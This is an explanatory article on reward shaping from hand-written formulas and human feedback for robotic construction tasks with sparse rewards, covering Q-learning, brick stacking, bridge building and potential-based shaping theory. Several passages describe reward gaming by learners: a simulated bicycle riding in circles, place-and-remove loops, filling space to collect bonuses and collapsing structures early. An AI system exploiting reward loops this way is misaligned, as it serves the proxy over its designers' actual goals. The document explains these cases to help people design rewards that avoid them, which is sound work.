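# Reward shaping from human feedback for long building tasks with sparse rewards

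## Why success is hard to find in building tasks

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a numerical reward. In a building task, the obvious reward is one for the finished work, such as 1 when the tower stands and 0 otherwise. A program that begins by placing blocks at random may never finish a tower, so it never receives the 1 and has nothing to learn from. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way. A designer can write them as a formula, a person can give them while watching the program work, or a model fitted to human judgements can predict them.

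### The parts of a learning problem

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of sequential decisions. The state is the situation at a given moment, which in construction means the blocks already in place. An action changes the state, for instance by adding a block. After each action the learner receives a reward, which may be zero. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, often by assigning a probability to every available action. An attempt, called an "episode", runs from the empty site until the structure is complete or collapses, or the learner uses up its allowance of blocks.

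The learner tries to make its return as large as possible. The return is the sum of the rewards in an attempt, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return calculated from the first step. A value function estimates the return the learner can expect from a state, or from taking a particular action in a state.

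Among the standard algorithms that Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, review is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. After each step it corrects the estimate for the action it has just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate of the step's value (its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the previous estimate.

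The formula also shows why a learner can't improve if it never receives a reward. Suppose every estimate starts at zero. A failed attempt brings only zero rewards, so the bracket equals zero and no estimate changes, even after a thousand towers have fallen. Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the policy directly. In their simplest form, they scale each adjustment by the return, so a return of zero leaves the policy unchanged.

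A learner must find a reward and then work out which of its earlier actions caused it. The first problem, exploration, requires trying actions whose results are still unknown. A common method usually takes the action that looks best, but takes a random one with some small probability. A learner that explores poorly may never build a tower that stands. The second problem is called credit assignment. A learner that builds a standing tower by luck still has to determine which placements mattered.

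Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes several ways a reward can be a poor guide. A sparse reward appears only after a long run of steps. A delayed reward comes too late for the learner to easily link it to the action that earned it, and a coarse reward scores a whole attempt without showing which decisions helped. A reward for a standing tower has all of these faults. A dense reward gives the learner feedback at most steps, such as a number that rises as the structure gets closer to its goal.

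### What construction adds

Construction makes both exploration and credit assignment harder, mainly because each placement depends on the ones before it. *Learning to Build* (Wang, Kirschner and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to assemble square and trapezoidal blocks, without a blueprint, into structures that reach given target points and avoid obstacles. Every block changes which placements are possible next, and the set of valid placements grows combinatorially with the structure. Even with a blueprint, finding an order of assembly that keeps the half-built structure stable is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. A*, a classical search algorithm that Wang and colleagues ran for comparison, failed on one of their fifteen tasks, although all of them are two-dimensional.

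Mistakes can also stay hidden for a while. In *Learning to build covering structures with continuous adjustments*, Vallat, Kamgarpour and Parascho (2026) had one robot add blocks to an arch while another held up its free end, with only compression and friction keeping the blocks together. A poor placement may bring such an arch down at once, or leave it standing but certain to fall several blocks later, whatever the robots do next. Delayed collapse is harder to learn from because the fall directly follows a harmless placement, and the real mistake was made earlier. Spanning structures also can't support themselves until the last block closes the gap. Builders normally prop them up with scaffolding, which Vallat, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced with robot arms in a bridge-building simulator in *Reinforcement learning for scaffold-free construction of spanning structures*.

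Success also depends on precision, because small position errors add up from block to block, most of all in tall or complicated assemblies. Wang and colleagues therefore scan the structure after every placement and give the policy the measured position of the new block instead of the intended one. In the arch study, a little noise at each step could make the arch drift until it no longer covered its whole target area. For close-fitting work such as window installation, *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) calls credit assignment under sparse success signals "a fundamental bottleneck", and adds that exploration stalls when success requires coordinated behaviour over a long stretch.

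Wang and colleagues considered the simplest reward, +1 for a block that lands on a target and nothing otherwise. They rejected it because it "severely slows learning", and instead used a dense reward that grows as blocks approach the target.

### A running example

In a small model of the problem, a structure needs n blocks, each put in the right place and in the right order. At every placement the learner has six options, one of which is correct. The task reward is 1 if all n blocks are right and 0 otherwise, and the learner gets no feedback during the attempt. The learner can also remove blocks, but the odds below count only attempts that consist of n placements.

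A learner that guesses gets all n blocks right with probability (1/6)ⁿ. For four blocks, that is one attempt in 1,296, so a simulator that ran one attempt per second would take about 22 minutes on average to succeed once. For ten blocks, the odds are about one in 60 million, and the same simulator would need nearly two years. A physical robot that took a minute over each attempt would need about 115 years.

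The learner then gains little from its first success. Q-learning raises its estimate only for the tenth placement, because only that placement is directly followed by a reward. The estimate for the ninth placement rises when the learner next gets nine blocks right in a row, which happens about once in ten million attempts by guessing. Many algorithms reduce this problem by storing past steps and learning from them repeatedly, as both the arch-building system and that of Wang and colleagues do. This passes credit back to earlier placements after a success, but it doesn't make the first success more likely.

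If a reliable observer told the learner after each block whether it was right, the learner would make at most five wrong tries at each of ten places, or fifty in all. Each extra block would add at most five wrong tries, whereas without the observer it multiplies the expected number of attempts by six. Shaping is appealing mostly because of this difference, though the benefit depends entirely on the observer being right. A penalty for collapse would provide the same information if every wrong block fell immediately. Vallat and colleagues subtract 1 point when their arch-building learner's structure collapses, but this may happen several blocks after the mistake, so the penalty doesn't reliably identify which block was wrong. They also reward the learner for the area that each new block covers.

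Removing blocks lets the learner undo a mistake, but it also lets the structure return to an earlier state. A learner rewarded for each correct block could take one off, put it back and get the same reward again.

The model leaves out many details, some of which make real building harder. Positions are continuous. The arch-building policy picks one of three block types and then four numbers that set the block's position and angle, so the chance of placing a block correctly by luck depends on how much error the structure can tolerate. The number of options also usually changes as the structure grows, instead of staying at six. A robot can also choose correctly and then place the block badly.

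Other omissions make the model underestimate the odds of success. Many different structures may count as a success, as in the tasks of Wang and colleagues, which specify targets and obstacles but not the shape in between. Their system also rules out colliding and unstable placements before the policy chooses, which prevents immediate collapses in simulation. And a neural network applies what it learns in one state to similar states, whereas the guesser in the example starts over every time. The figure of 60 million illustrates how fast the odds fall as a task gets longer, but it doesn't predict how any particular robot will perform.

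### Rare rewards and unwritten rewards

In the running example, the reward is well defined. A few lines of code could check the blocks, and the only problem is that the check nearly always returns zero. A program can also check stability by calculating whether some combination of compressive and friction forces would hold every block still.

Other building tasks have no such check. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) proposed a Minecraft contest whose tasks included building a house in the style of the surrounding village. The organizers chose human judges because they expected a hard-coded reward to be difficult to write. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) observes that defining a valid reward can be as hard as solving the problem itself. It adds that a true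 reward function may not exist for matters of taste, because people's preferences are subjective and may be inconsistent.

These two problems both leave the learner without useful rewards, but they need different remedies. A learner can eventually find a rare reward through better exploration, more computing time or a well-placed hint. None of these helps with the village house, because the learner has no written rule for picking out good houses, even if it builds a million of them.

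In their bridge simulator, Vallat and colleagues count a structure as a success as soon as it is stable. They acknowledge that they did not investigate what would make it optimal, which would involve balancing material against robustness. In their view, that balance depends mostly on human expertise and regulations. A clear pass-or-fail test may therefore leave out much of what an engineer would want.

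### Three uses of human feedback

The word "shaping" comes from animal training, where the trainer rewards rough approximations to the desired behaviour, then only closer ones. According to *The World's First Look at Shaping* (Peterson, 2001), the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two students first shaped an animal's behaviour by hand in 1943, when they taught a pigeon to bowl in a Minneapolis flour mill. Peterson dates the term's first appearance in print to 1951, in Skinner's *How to Teach Animals*.

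In machine learning, too, the person who watches the learner and responds is called the trainer. The trainer gives evaluative feedback by judging behaviour as good or bad, and corrective feedback by also saying what the learner should have done. Suppose the trainer presses a button to approve when the learner places its third block. That press can have quite different effects, depending on where the algorithm uses it.

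One option is to add the trainer's approval to the task reward. Najar and Chetouani write this as R′ = R + Rʰ, where R is the task reward and Rʰ is the trainer's signal expressed as a number. The learner treats the sum like any other reward, so over repeated attempts the approval also raises its estimates for the two blocks that came before the third. Bahrpeyma uses "reward shaping" only for additions like this, where the learner trains on the sum but its developers still judge it by R alone.

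Feedback can also replace the task reward. Developers typically fit a reward model to many human judgements and train the policy on the model's predictions. Whether the structure stands then affects training only as far as those judgements reflect it. Replacement suits the village house, which has no R to add feedback to, but it leaves the developers without an independent check. They need further human judgement, or some other outside measure, to find out whether the reward model is wrong. With a rare but well-defined reward, they can always check whether the tower is standing.

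The remaining option is to leave the reward alone and steer the policy directly. Approving a placement then makes the learner more likely to repeat it the next time it is in that state. A trainer can also act before the choice, by suggesting one block or ruling out all but a few. Najar and Chetouani, who use "shaping" for every method of using advice in learning, distinguish signals that alter the value function, the policy or a single decision. All of these can leave the task reward unchanged. Steering gives the learner no reason to accumulate approval, though a mistaken trainer can still mislead it. In a sparse-reward task, steering mainly helps direct exploration. Metz and colleagues note that people who know the environment can guide a learner through a large space of states, or move it on when it has settled for a poor solution.

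## Intermediate rewards written by hand

Designers who write intermediate rewards by hand must decide which steps to reward and by how much. Studies of stacking and bridge-building show how designers make these choices and what can go wrong.

### Stacking one brick on another

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The policy set the speeds of nine joints, six in the arm and three in the fingers, every 50 milliseconds. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds.

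A reward for success alone was enough for learners to master grasping and stacking separately. For grasping, they received 1 whenever the brick was off the table. For stacking, they began with the brick already in the gripper and received 1 whenever the bricks were stacked. With the most data-efficient settings, the first successful policies for each appeared after 200,000 to 300,000 steps. The full task was much harder, because random movements almost never produce a good grasp followed by a stack.

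Popov and colleagues therefore wrote what they call a composite reward, which rises as the learner completes parts of the task. It has three fixed amounts:

- 0.125 when the point between the fingertips is inside a box around the first brick
- 0.25 when that brick is at least 3 cm above the table, which is only possible if the arm is holding it
- 1 when the bricks are stacked

Two more terms vary smoothly with distance. One rises from 0 to 0.125 as the fingertips approach the first brick. The other applies only while the arm holds the brick and rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as the brick approaches its place on top of the second brick.

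Together, the terms make the reward rise gradually to 0.125 during the approach, jump to 0.25 at the lift, rise gradually towards 0.5 as the brick nears its place, and jump to 1 when the bricks are stacked. The learner receives the current amount at every step, so its total depends on how long it stays at each level. Without discounting, a learner that held the brick just short of its place for a whole attempt would earn at most 75. One that stacked the bricks within 50 steps and then left them alone would earn 100 from the remaining steps.

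Popov and colleagues compared four versions of the reward, with ten learners for each. Learners rewarded only for stacking made no progress. Those also rewarded for grasping learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding a reward for reaching the brick made grasping much quicker to learn, but these learners never got beyond grasping. Only the full version, with both distance terms, led to stacking. Learning took fewer than 10 million steps, which 16 robots could collect in under ten hours. In a separate test, the trained policies stacked successfully from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

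Designing this reward took some trial and error. In one failed version, the learner gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, it didn't stack the bricks because doing so meant losing the grasping reward before earning the stacking reward. In a third, it flipped the brick over because the program measured the brick's height from the wrong point.

In the same study, Popov and colleagues also changed where attempts began. In one experiment, some attempts started with the brick already in the gripper. This improved the results for every shaped reward, and a few learners could now solve the whole task with only the grasping reward added. Learners rewarded for stacking alone still failed. The researchers then started attempts at random points along the path of a controller that could already stack. With the stacking reward alone, all the learners now succeeded within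 about 1 million steps, or less than an hour on 16 robots. That figure makes the method look slightly better than it is, since it requires a controller or human demonstrator that can already do the task.

The 2017 Lego study took place in simulation, and its policy received the exact positions of both bricks. *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (Lee, Devin and colleagues, 2021) used real robots that worked from camera images and stacked objects with slanted or many-sided shapes. It still used a shaped reward to train expert policies in simulation. A camera-based policy then learned to imitate the experts and succeeded in 67.9% of real attempts on five test combinations of objects. Further training on 85,213 recorded real attempts, with a reward only for success, raised this to 81.6%.

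Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, gathered about 400,000 attempts on real robots, without a simulator, and reached 96% on the same five combinations. They still used hand-written rewards, with separate formulas for opening the gripper, reaching and grasping, lifting, placing, stacking, and letting go of the stacked object. But each formula trained its own policy, so the policy for the final task did not lose a lifting reward when it let go. The policies received only camera images and the robot's own sensor readings, but the program that calculated the rewards also tracked the objects' positions, which required extra equipment around the robot.

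### A bridge between two supports

A bridge needs more blocks than a stack of two, and it can collapse at any point during construction. In a 2023 simulator by Vallat and colleagues, two robots build a bridge across a gap between two supports on a flat grid of equilateral triangles. The blocks are hexagons because rectangular blocks are hard to build into an arch without glue. While one robot holds the newest block, the other releases the block before it and places the next. The attempt ends if the structure collapses, blocks overlap, or the bridge connects the supports and stands without either robot holding it.

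The reward adds up six features of each placement, each multiplied by a weight. El Amrani (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for the Construction of Spanning Structures*, writes it as:

r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + w₆φ₆(s, a)

Each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. The weights come from Vallat (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Assembly of a Spanning Structure*, the master's thesis behind the simulator. Vallat tried several sets by hand and chose this one:

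| Feature | When it applies | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The bridge connects the supports and stands unaided | 5 |
| Failure | The structure collapses or blocks overlap | −2 |
| Closer | The new block narrows the gap | 0.4 |
| Sides | For each face where the new block touches the structure | 0.05 |
| Opposing sides | The new block touches the structure on opposite faces | 0 |
| Action | Every placement | −0.2 |

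In a version with two independent controllers, a robot that stayed still also lost 0.3 per turn.

Vallat found that the weights changed the shape of the structures. A large bonus for narrowing the gap led to direct bridges, and a smaller bonus led to more roundabout ones. The bonus for touching sides produced more intricate and stable structures. Vallat had intended to penalize opposing sides, because a block that slides between two opposite faces must fit exactly and may disturb the structure as it goes in. Vallat warns that without this penalty most structures would probably be impossible to build, but its final weight is zero.

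The "closer" bonus is the same whether a block narrows the gap by a little or a lot, so a learner earns more from many small advances than from a few large ones. This favours long, curved structures, which Vallat considered an advantage because a semicircle is a good shape for a self-supporting arch.

The penalty for each action sped up learning, but sometimes taught the learner to fail as early as possible. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.9. Without bonuses, a learner that can't yet build anything useful gets a return of −2.2 if its first block causes a collapse. If it keeps placing useless blocks forever, its return is −2, because 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.9² × 0.2 + … adds up to 2. Avoiding collapse is therefore worth at most 0.2. If the penalty were 0.3 per block, an immediate collapse would give −2.3 and endless building −3, so the learner would do better to bring the structure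 down at once.

Vallat and colleagues first trained on gaps of one to seven triangles. A single controller for both robots learned to bridge gaps of up to five. Two controllers that learned independently bridged only gaps of one or two, which didn't require the robots to take turns supporting the structure.

For wider gaps, they added hourglass-shaped blocks and required each new block to touch the previous one. They then trained two algorithms with the same reward on gaps of one to nineteen triangles. Advantage actor-critic, which explores only by taking an occasional random action, never bridged a gap wider than four triangles and built the same structure in 90% of its attempts. Soft actor-critic, which keeps a set amount of randomness in its choices but favours promising actions, completed some bridges in every range of widths, including the widest, from eleven to nineteen. Good exploration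 was still necessary with a dense reward.

Two real robot arms then built two of the bridges from 3D-printed blocks, with sandpaper on the faces to match the simulator's friction. Both attempts succeeded, though the team had to plan the arms' movements separately because the simulator didn't model them.

According to Vallat, a learner can build a bridge with rewards for success and failure alone, but this generally works worse than a denser reward. The thesis compares ways of representing the structure, one controller with two, and the two algorithms, but it uses the same weights for the six reward features throughout, so it can't show how much each feature helped.

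### Building without a blueprint

More recent systems use simpler formulas. Wang and colleagues, whose robot builds towards target points without a blueprint, base their reward on a 64-by-64-pixel map of the building area. Their program adds two bell-shaped curves around every target, so each pixel's value depends on how close it is to a target. One curve has a standard deviation of 1, the side length of a square block, and spreads into the surrounding space. The other has a standard deviation of 0.1 and makes a sharp peak at the target. The program then subtracts a small constant, 5 divided by the number of pixels, from every pixel.

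The reward for a placement is the sum of the values under the new block:

r(A, T) = φ(A)ᵀρ(T)

Here φ(A) is an image of the block that action A adds, with 1 where the block is and 0 elsewhere, and ρ(T) is the map for task T. The learner gets a positive reward for placing a block near a target and a small penalty, proportional to the block's size, for placing one far from every target. The penalty discourages it from using more material than it needs.

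This formula has no penalty for collapse, because the program has already ruled out unstable placements. It also has no bonus for finishing, and the attempt ends once the learner reaches all the targets. The sharp peaks reward the learner for reaching a target, while the rest of the formula is shaping.

Wang and colleagues also divide the value function into two parts. For each possible placement, a neural network predicts an image of where this block and later ones will go, with later blocks counting for less. These predictions are called successor features, and the value of a placement is the predicted image multiplied by the map:

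Q(S, A, T) = Ψ(S, A, T)ᵀρ(T)

S is the structure so far and Ψ is the predicted image. The network learns to predict Ψ much as Q-learning learns values, with the image of the new block in place of the reward. A single network can handle all fifteen tasks, each with its own map, and its predictions also let the designers see what structure the learner is working toward.

During training, the learner always takes the placement with the highest estimated value, with no random exploration. This probably works because the dense reward leads the learner to prefer some placements from the start.

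Over five training runs, the policies solved an average of 13 to 14 of the 15 tasks, and the number of blocks in each structure fell from about ten to five or six. The policy that Wang and colleagues chose for their robot solved all 15 tasks in simulation but was less reliable on unfamiliar layouts. Its success rate stayed around 80% when they moved an entire task sideways and dropped to about 50% for layouts halfway between two training tasks.

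The real robot completed 12 of the 14 tasks it attempted. In one of the failed tasks, the gripper couldn't place a block without hitting something. In the other, small errors built up until the policy could no longer correct them. Two of the completed tasks needed a second try because the structures collapsed the first time, although the simulator had classed them as stable. Wang and colleagues left out the fifteenth task because its structure was barely stable even in theory. Their stability check only classes a structure as stable or unstable, so the learner gets no extra reward for building with a margin of safety.

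The 2026 arch-building system of Vallat and colleagues has an even shorter formula, with only the −1 for a collapse and a reward proportional to the target area each new block covers. An attempt counts as a success when a corner of the newest block is below ground level, which means the arch has reached the ground on the far side. As in the system of Wang and colleagues, finishing earns no extra reward.

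The target area is a narrow strip, so the learner gets more reward if it keeps the arch in one plane. A longer strip encourages wider arches. Designers can change the result by redrawing the strip instead of adjusting reward weights. The reward is still dense, but covering the strip is also the structure's stated purpose, so the shaping reward is hard to separate from the task reward.

Vallat and colleagues developed a version of soft actor-critic that chooses both the type of block and its position, and compared it with an older algorithm called hybrid PPO. Averaged over three runs, their version earned a higher total reward, while hybrid PPO converged on poorer solutions. Each step of their version took about five times as long as a step of hybrid PPO. Total reward doesn't show how often each algorithm completed an arch.

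Vallat and colleagues also forced the trained policy to make two unplanned placements, at the second and fourth steps. It adjusted the later blocks and finished with nearly the same arch. Two real robots then built one arch from 3D-printed blocks, with a camera measuring the blocks after each placement. This arch stayed closer to the intended plane than one they built from a fixed plan. The result is encouraging, but one arch is not enough to estimate the system's reliability.

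### The costs of writing rewards by hand

According to El Amrani, the bridge reward took a long time to tune, and maximizing it might not produce the structure the designers wanted. Tuning is slow because designers usually have to train a policy to find out what a set of weights does. For the wider bridges, a training run took about a day and a half on 36 processors and a graphics card, so trying ten sets of weights one after another would take about 15 days. El Amrani kept the six features but learned their weights from preferences between attempts. *Learning to Assemble with Alternative Plans* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a curriculum to deal with sparse rewards in assembly.

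A carefully tuned set of weights may not suit the next task. Popov and colleagues expected the idea of a composite reward to work elsewhere, but described their own formulas as specific to stacking. Even within one kind of task, the balance between the rewards depends on the length of the task. With the bridge reward, if every block narrows the gap, the success bonus in a five-block bridge adds about 3.3 to the return from the first step, and the bonuses for narrowing the gap add about 1.6. In a twenty-block bridge, success adds only 0.7 because of discounting, while narrowing the gap adds 3.5. At the start of a long bridge, the learner therefore has much more to gain from the shaping than from finishing. Vallat's weights still worked to some extent for gaps of very different widths, so this shift doesn't necessarily make them useless, but the designer would have to recheck them for a longer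 bridge or a different discount factor.

Wang and colleagues' map avoids some of this work because the same formula applies to any arrangement of targets. A person still had to choose the widths of the two curves and the penalty for using material. Someone must also be able to mark the goal as points in space, so the map would be little help with the village house in Minecraft.

Finally, the features only approximate what the designers want. The bonus for touching sides was meant to help the learner build firm supports for a longer bridge. When Vallat's learners couldn't find a way across, they filled the available space with blocks to collect the bonus. The bonus for narrowing the gap could also mislead them. The single controller did worse on gaps of three and four triangles than on a gap of five, where the obvious first move, placing a block at the edge of each support, is correct. At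 a gap of three, that move makes the bridge impossible to finish.

The success feature is also an approximation. Vallat and colleagues test each bridge only under its own weight, so a bridge can earn the full 5 points even if it would collapse under a person walking across it.

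## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A shaping reward can change which behaviour earns the most reward. In the standard example, from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learner to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal and did not penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting reward on the half of each lap that headed towards the goal.

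A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) published a rule in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* for writing shaping rewards that can't make such a loop worthwhile. Shaping that follows the rule leaves the best policy unchanged, however poor the designer's hints are, but the rule doesn't guarantee how quickly the learner finds that policy.

### Reward loops

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) simplifies the bicycle example to a row of positions that leads to a goal. Every step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward is worth 2 and a step back is still worth −1, so going forward and back earns 1 each time. Without discounting, a learner that keeps doing this eventually earns more than one that finishes.

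The running example of block placement has the same weakness, because the learner can remove blocks. Suppose the structure has four blocks, the discount factor is 0.9, and the learner gets a task reward of 1 for finishing and a bonus of 0.5 for each correct placement. A learner that places all four blocks gets 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.729 × 1.5, or about 2.45. One that places and removes the first block forever gets 0.5 on every other step, for a return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.63. A learner that places three blocks and then keeps removing and replacing the third gets even more, about 3.08, and also never finishes the structure.

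Making the bonus smaller doesn't reliably fix the problem. With three blocks in place, looping gives a higher return than finishing whenever the bonus is above about 0.27. If the discount factor is 0.99, that limit drops to about 0.02, because later rounds of the loop are discounted less.

Subtracting 0.5 for every removal still leaves a small net reward of 0.05 per round, because the penalty comes one step after the bonus and discounting shrinks it to 0.45. A trainer who praises placements and ignores removals can create the same kind of loop without writing any formula.

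### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell start from a potential function Φ, which gives every state a score. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is the discounted difference between the two scores:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The learner trains on the task reward plus F. According to the theorem, a policy is optimal with this sum if and only if it is optimal with the task reward alone.

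The proof adds up the shaping rewards over an attempt. Suppose the learner passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and stops at sₖ after k steps. Its discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵏΦ(sₖ) − Φ(s₀)

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁), and the second, once discounted, subtracts the same amount. Every score in the middle cancels in this way, leaving only the two end terms of what is called a telescoping sum. If the attempt goes on forever, the term containing γᵏ shrinks to zero, provided that Φ is bounded. If the attempt ends, the designer has to set the final potential to zero to remove that term.

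In both cases the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). The learner can't influence this amount, because s₀ is the state it started from. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same constant, so the policy with the highest return stays the same. This also holds when outcomes are random, because the shaping rewards have the same sum for every possible sequence of states, and therefore on average.

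Klassen gives a second proof, which shows how shaping affects individual estimates. For any policy, shaping lowers the value of each action in state s by exactly Φ(s). The differences in value between actions in the same state therefore stay the same, as do those between policies, so a policy that falls 0.01 short of the best with shaping also falls 0.01 short without it.

Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary when the designer knows nothing about how actions change the state or what the task reward is, because any other kind of added reward might then change the best policy. A designer who knows more can sometimes use other forms safely. For example, the bonus of 0.5 does no harm if the learner can't remove blocks and every attempt ends after four placements, because the complete structure then earns all the bonuses as well as the task reward. If the learner can remove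 blocks, it can earn more by repeatedly removing and replacing them than by finishing the structure. A potential-based reward prevents this without requiring the designer to find all such loops in advance.

Bahrpeyma reviews newer methods that rely on extra assumptions of this kind, mostly to keep bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states from changing the best policy. Generalized Reward Matching (2024) subtracts every bonus again before the attempt ends. Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (2025) uses the learner's value estimates to adjust the bonus, so that an action that is worse for the task can't score higher than a better one. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, this method kept the benefit of the bonuses, while earlier corrections did no better than exploring without bonuses.

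### Four blocks with a potential

In the four-block example, a natural potential is the fraction of the structure in place. It is 0 for the empty site and rises by 0.25 with each of the first three correct blocks. The fourth block completes the structure, so the attempt ends and the potential becomes 0.

| Placement | Φ before | Φ after | Shaping reward | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0 |
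| Second | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | 1 |

The learner now gets a positive reward for each of the first three blocks. On the last step the shaping reward is negative, but adding the larger task reward gives 0.25. The total return is 0.729, the same as with the task reward alone, because the potential of the empty site is zero.

Suppose the learner has placed one block, adds a second and then removes it. Adding it earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.25, or 0.2. Removing it earns 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.5, or −0.275. With the removal discounted by one step, the two steps together earn 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.275, or −0.0475.

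From a state with one block, the shaping rewards eventually add up to −0.25 whatever the learner does, so they don't really penalize looping. One round of the loop accounts for −0.0475 of that total, and the remaining −0.2025 follows later. Looping is a bad choice only because it postpones the task reward by two steps, which multiplies its value by 0.81. Bahrpeyma points out that single steps in a loop can still give a positive shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

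Designers can put many hand-written rewards into this form. In the Lego study by Popov and colleagues, the learner could collect reward at every step just by holding the brick near its place. If the designers used the same reward levels as a potential, the learner would receive only the discounted change in level, so holding the brick still would earn a slightly negative reward.

### The end of an attempt

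The rule that Φ must be zero at the end is easy to overlook, because the natural score for a finished tower is the highest one. Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that if the final potential isn't zero, the term γᵏΦ(sₖ) stays in the sum. This term depends on where the attempt ends, which the learner can influence.

In Grześ's example, a learner chooses between two endings. The first earns no task reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of zero, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for the first ending and 100 + 10γ for the second. The learner prefers the ending with no task reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

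The same thing could happen in construction. Suppose three blocks are standing and the fourth has a 30% chance of staying up. If it doesn't, the tower falls. The learner can try to place it or stop. Under the task reward alone, it should try. But if the potential still equals the fraction built when the attempt ends, trying is worth 0.3 × (1 + 0.9) − 0.75, or −0.18, and stopping is worth 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.75, or −0.075, so the learner does better to stop. If every ending has a potential of zero, trying is worth −0.45 and stopping −0.75, so it tries.

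Grześ had earlier suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero instead of the last potential. This doesn't solve the problem, because the potential of the state just before the end then stays in the sum.

The rule also covers attempts that run out of time. The designer must count the potential of the final state as zero, whatever that state is, because otherwise the learner earns shaping reward for an unfinished tower. The same state can keep its usual potential in attempts that pass through it and continue.

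The theorem gives a weaker guarantee when several learners train together, such as two robot controllers that build one bridge. Potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no learner could do better by changing only its own policy. Grześ showed that this also requires the potential to be zero at the end of each episode. Some equilibria are worse than others, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the robots reach.

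### The same guidance through initial values

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), Wiewiora proved that for some algorithms, potential-based shaping only changes the initial Q-values, rather than adding new information throughout training.

Consider two Q-learning programs that keep their estimates in a table. The first starts with all estimates at zero and receives shaping rewards. The second receives only the task reward, but its estimate for every action in state s starts at Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, their tables always differ by exactly Φ(s). To see why, take the second program's correction and write each of its estimates as Q + Φ:

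r + γ max[Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)] = r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The right-hand side is the first program's correction, including its shaping reward. The two programs therefore make the same changes at every step. They also choose the same actions if the choice depends only on differences between the estimated values of actions in the same state, as it does for a learner that usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.

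The four-block example shows how the guidance works. In the second program, all six actions start with an estimate of 0.25 when one block is in place. If the learner places the second block correctly, the estimate for that action moves towards 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. If it takes an action that makes no progress, the estimate for that action moves towards 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.225. The correct action rises above the others after a single try, long before the learner has finished a structure.

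A designer who uses a table can therefore skip the shaping rewards and fill in better starting values instead. A neural network has no table to fill in, and it changes its estimates for many states at once. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the two methods are equivalent with a neural network, or with action-selection rules that depend on the absolute size of the estimates.

### Potentials that change during training

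A potential based on human judgement or on the learner's own estimates will probably change as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to this case in 2012. Their shaping reward uses the potential in force at each moment:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The learner leaves s at time t and arrives in s′ at time t + 1. On the next step it subtracts Φₜ₊₁(s′), so the scores cancel as before and only −Φ₀(s₀) remains. The potential's updates can come from any source, including a trainer's feedback. Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, because no set of starting values has the same effect as a changing potential.

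The two potentials have to match in time, which can cause problems for learners that store old steps and train on them again. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two cases. If a program keeps the old score for s but recalculates the score for s′ with a newer potential, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee is lost. If it recalculates both with the current potential, the reward has the correct form at that moment, but the reward for the same stored step will change after the next update. The theorem doesn't cover how well the learner learns from these changing rewards.

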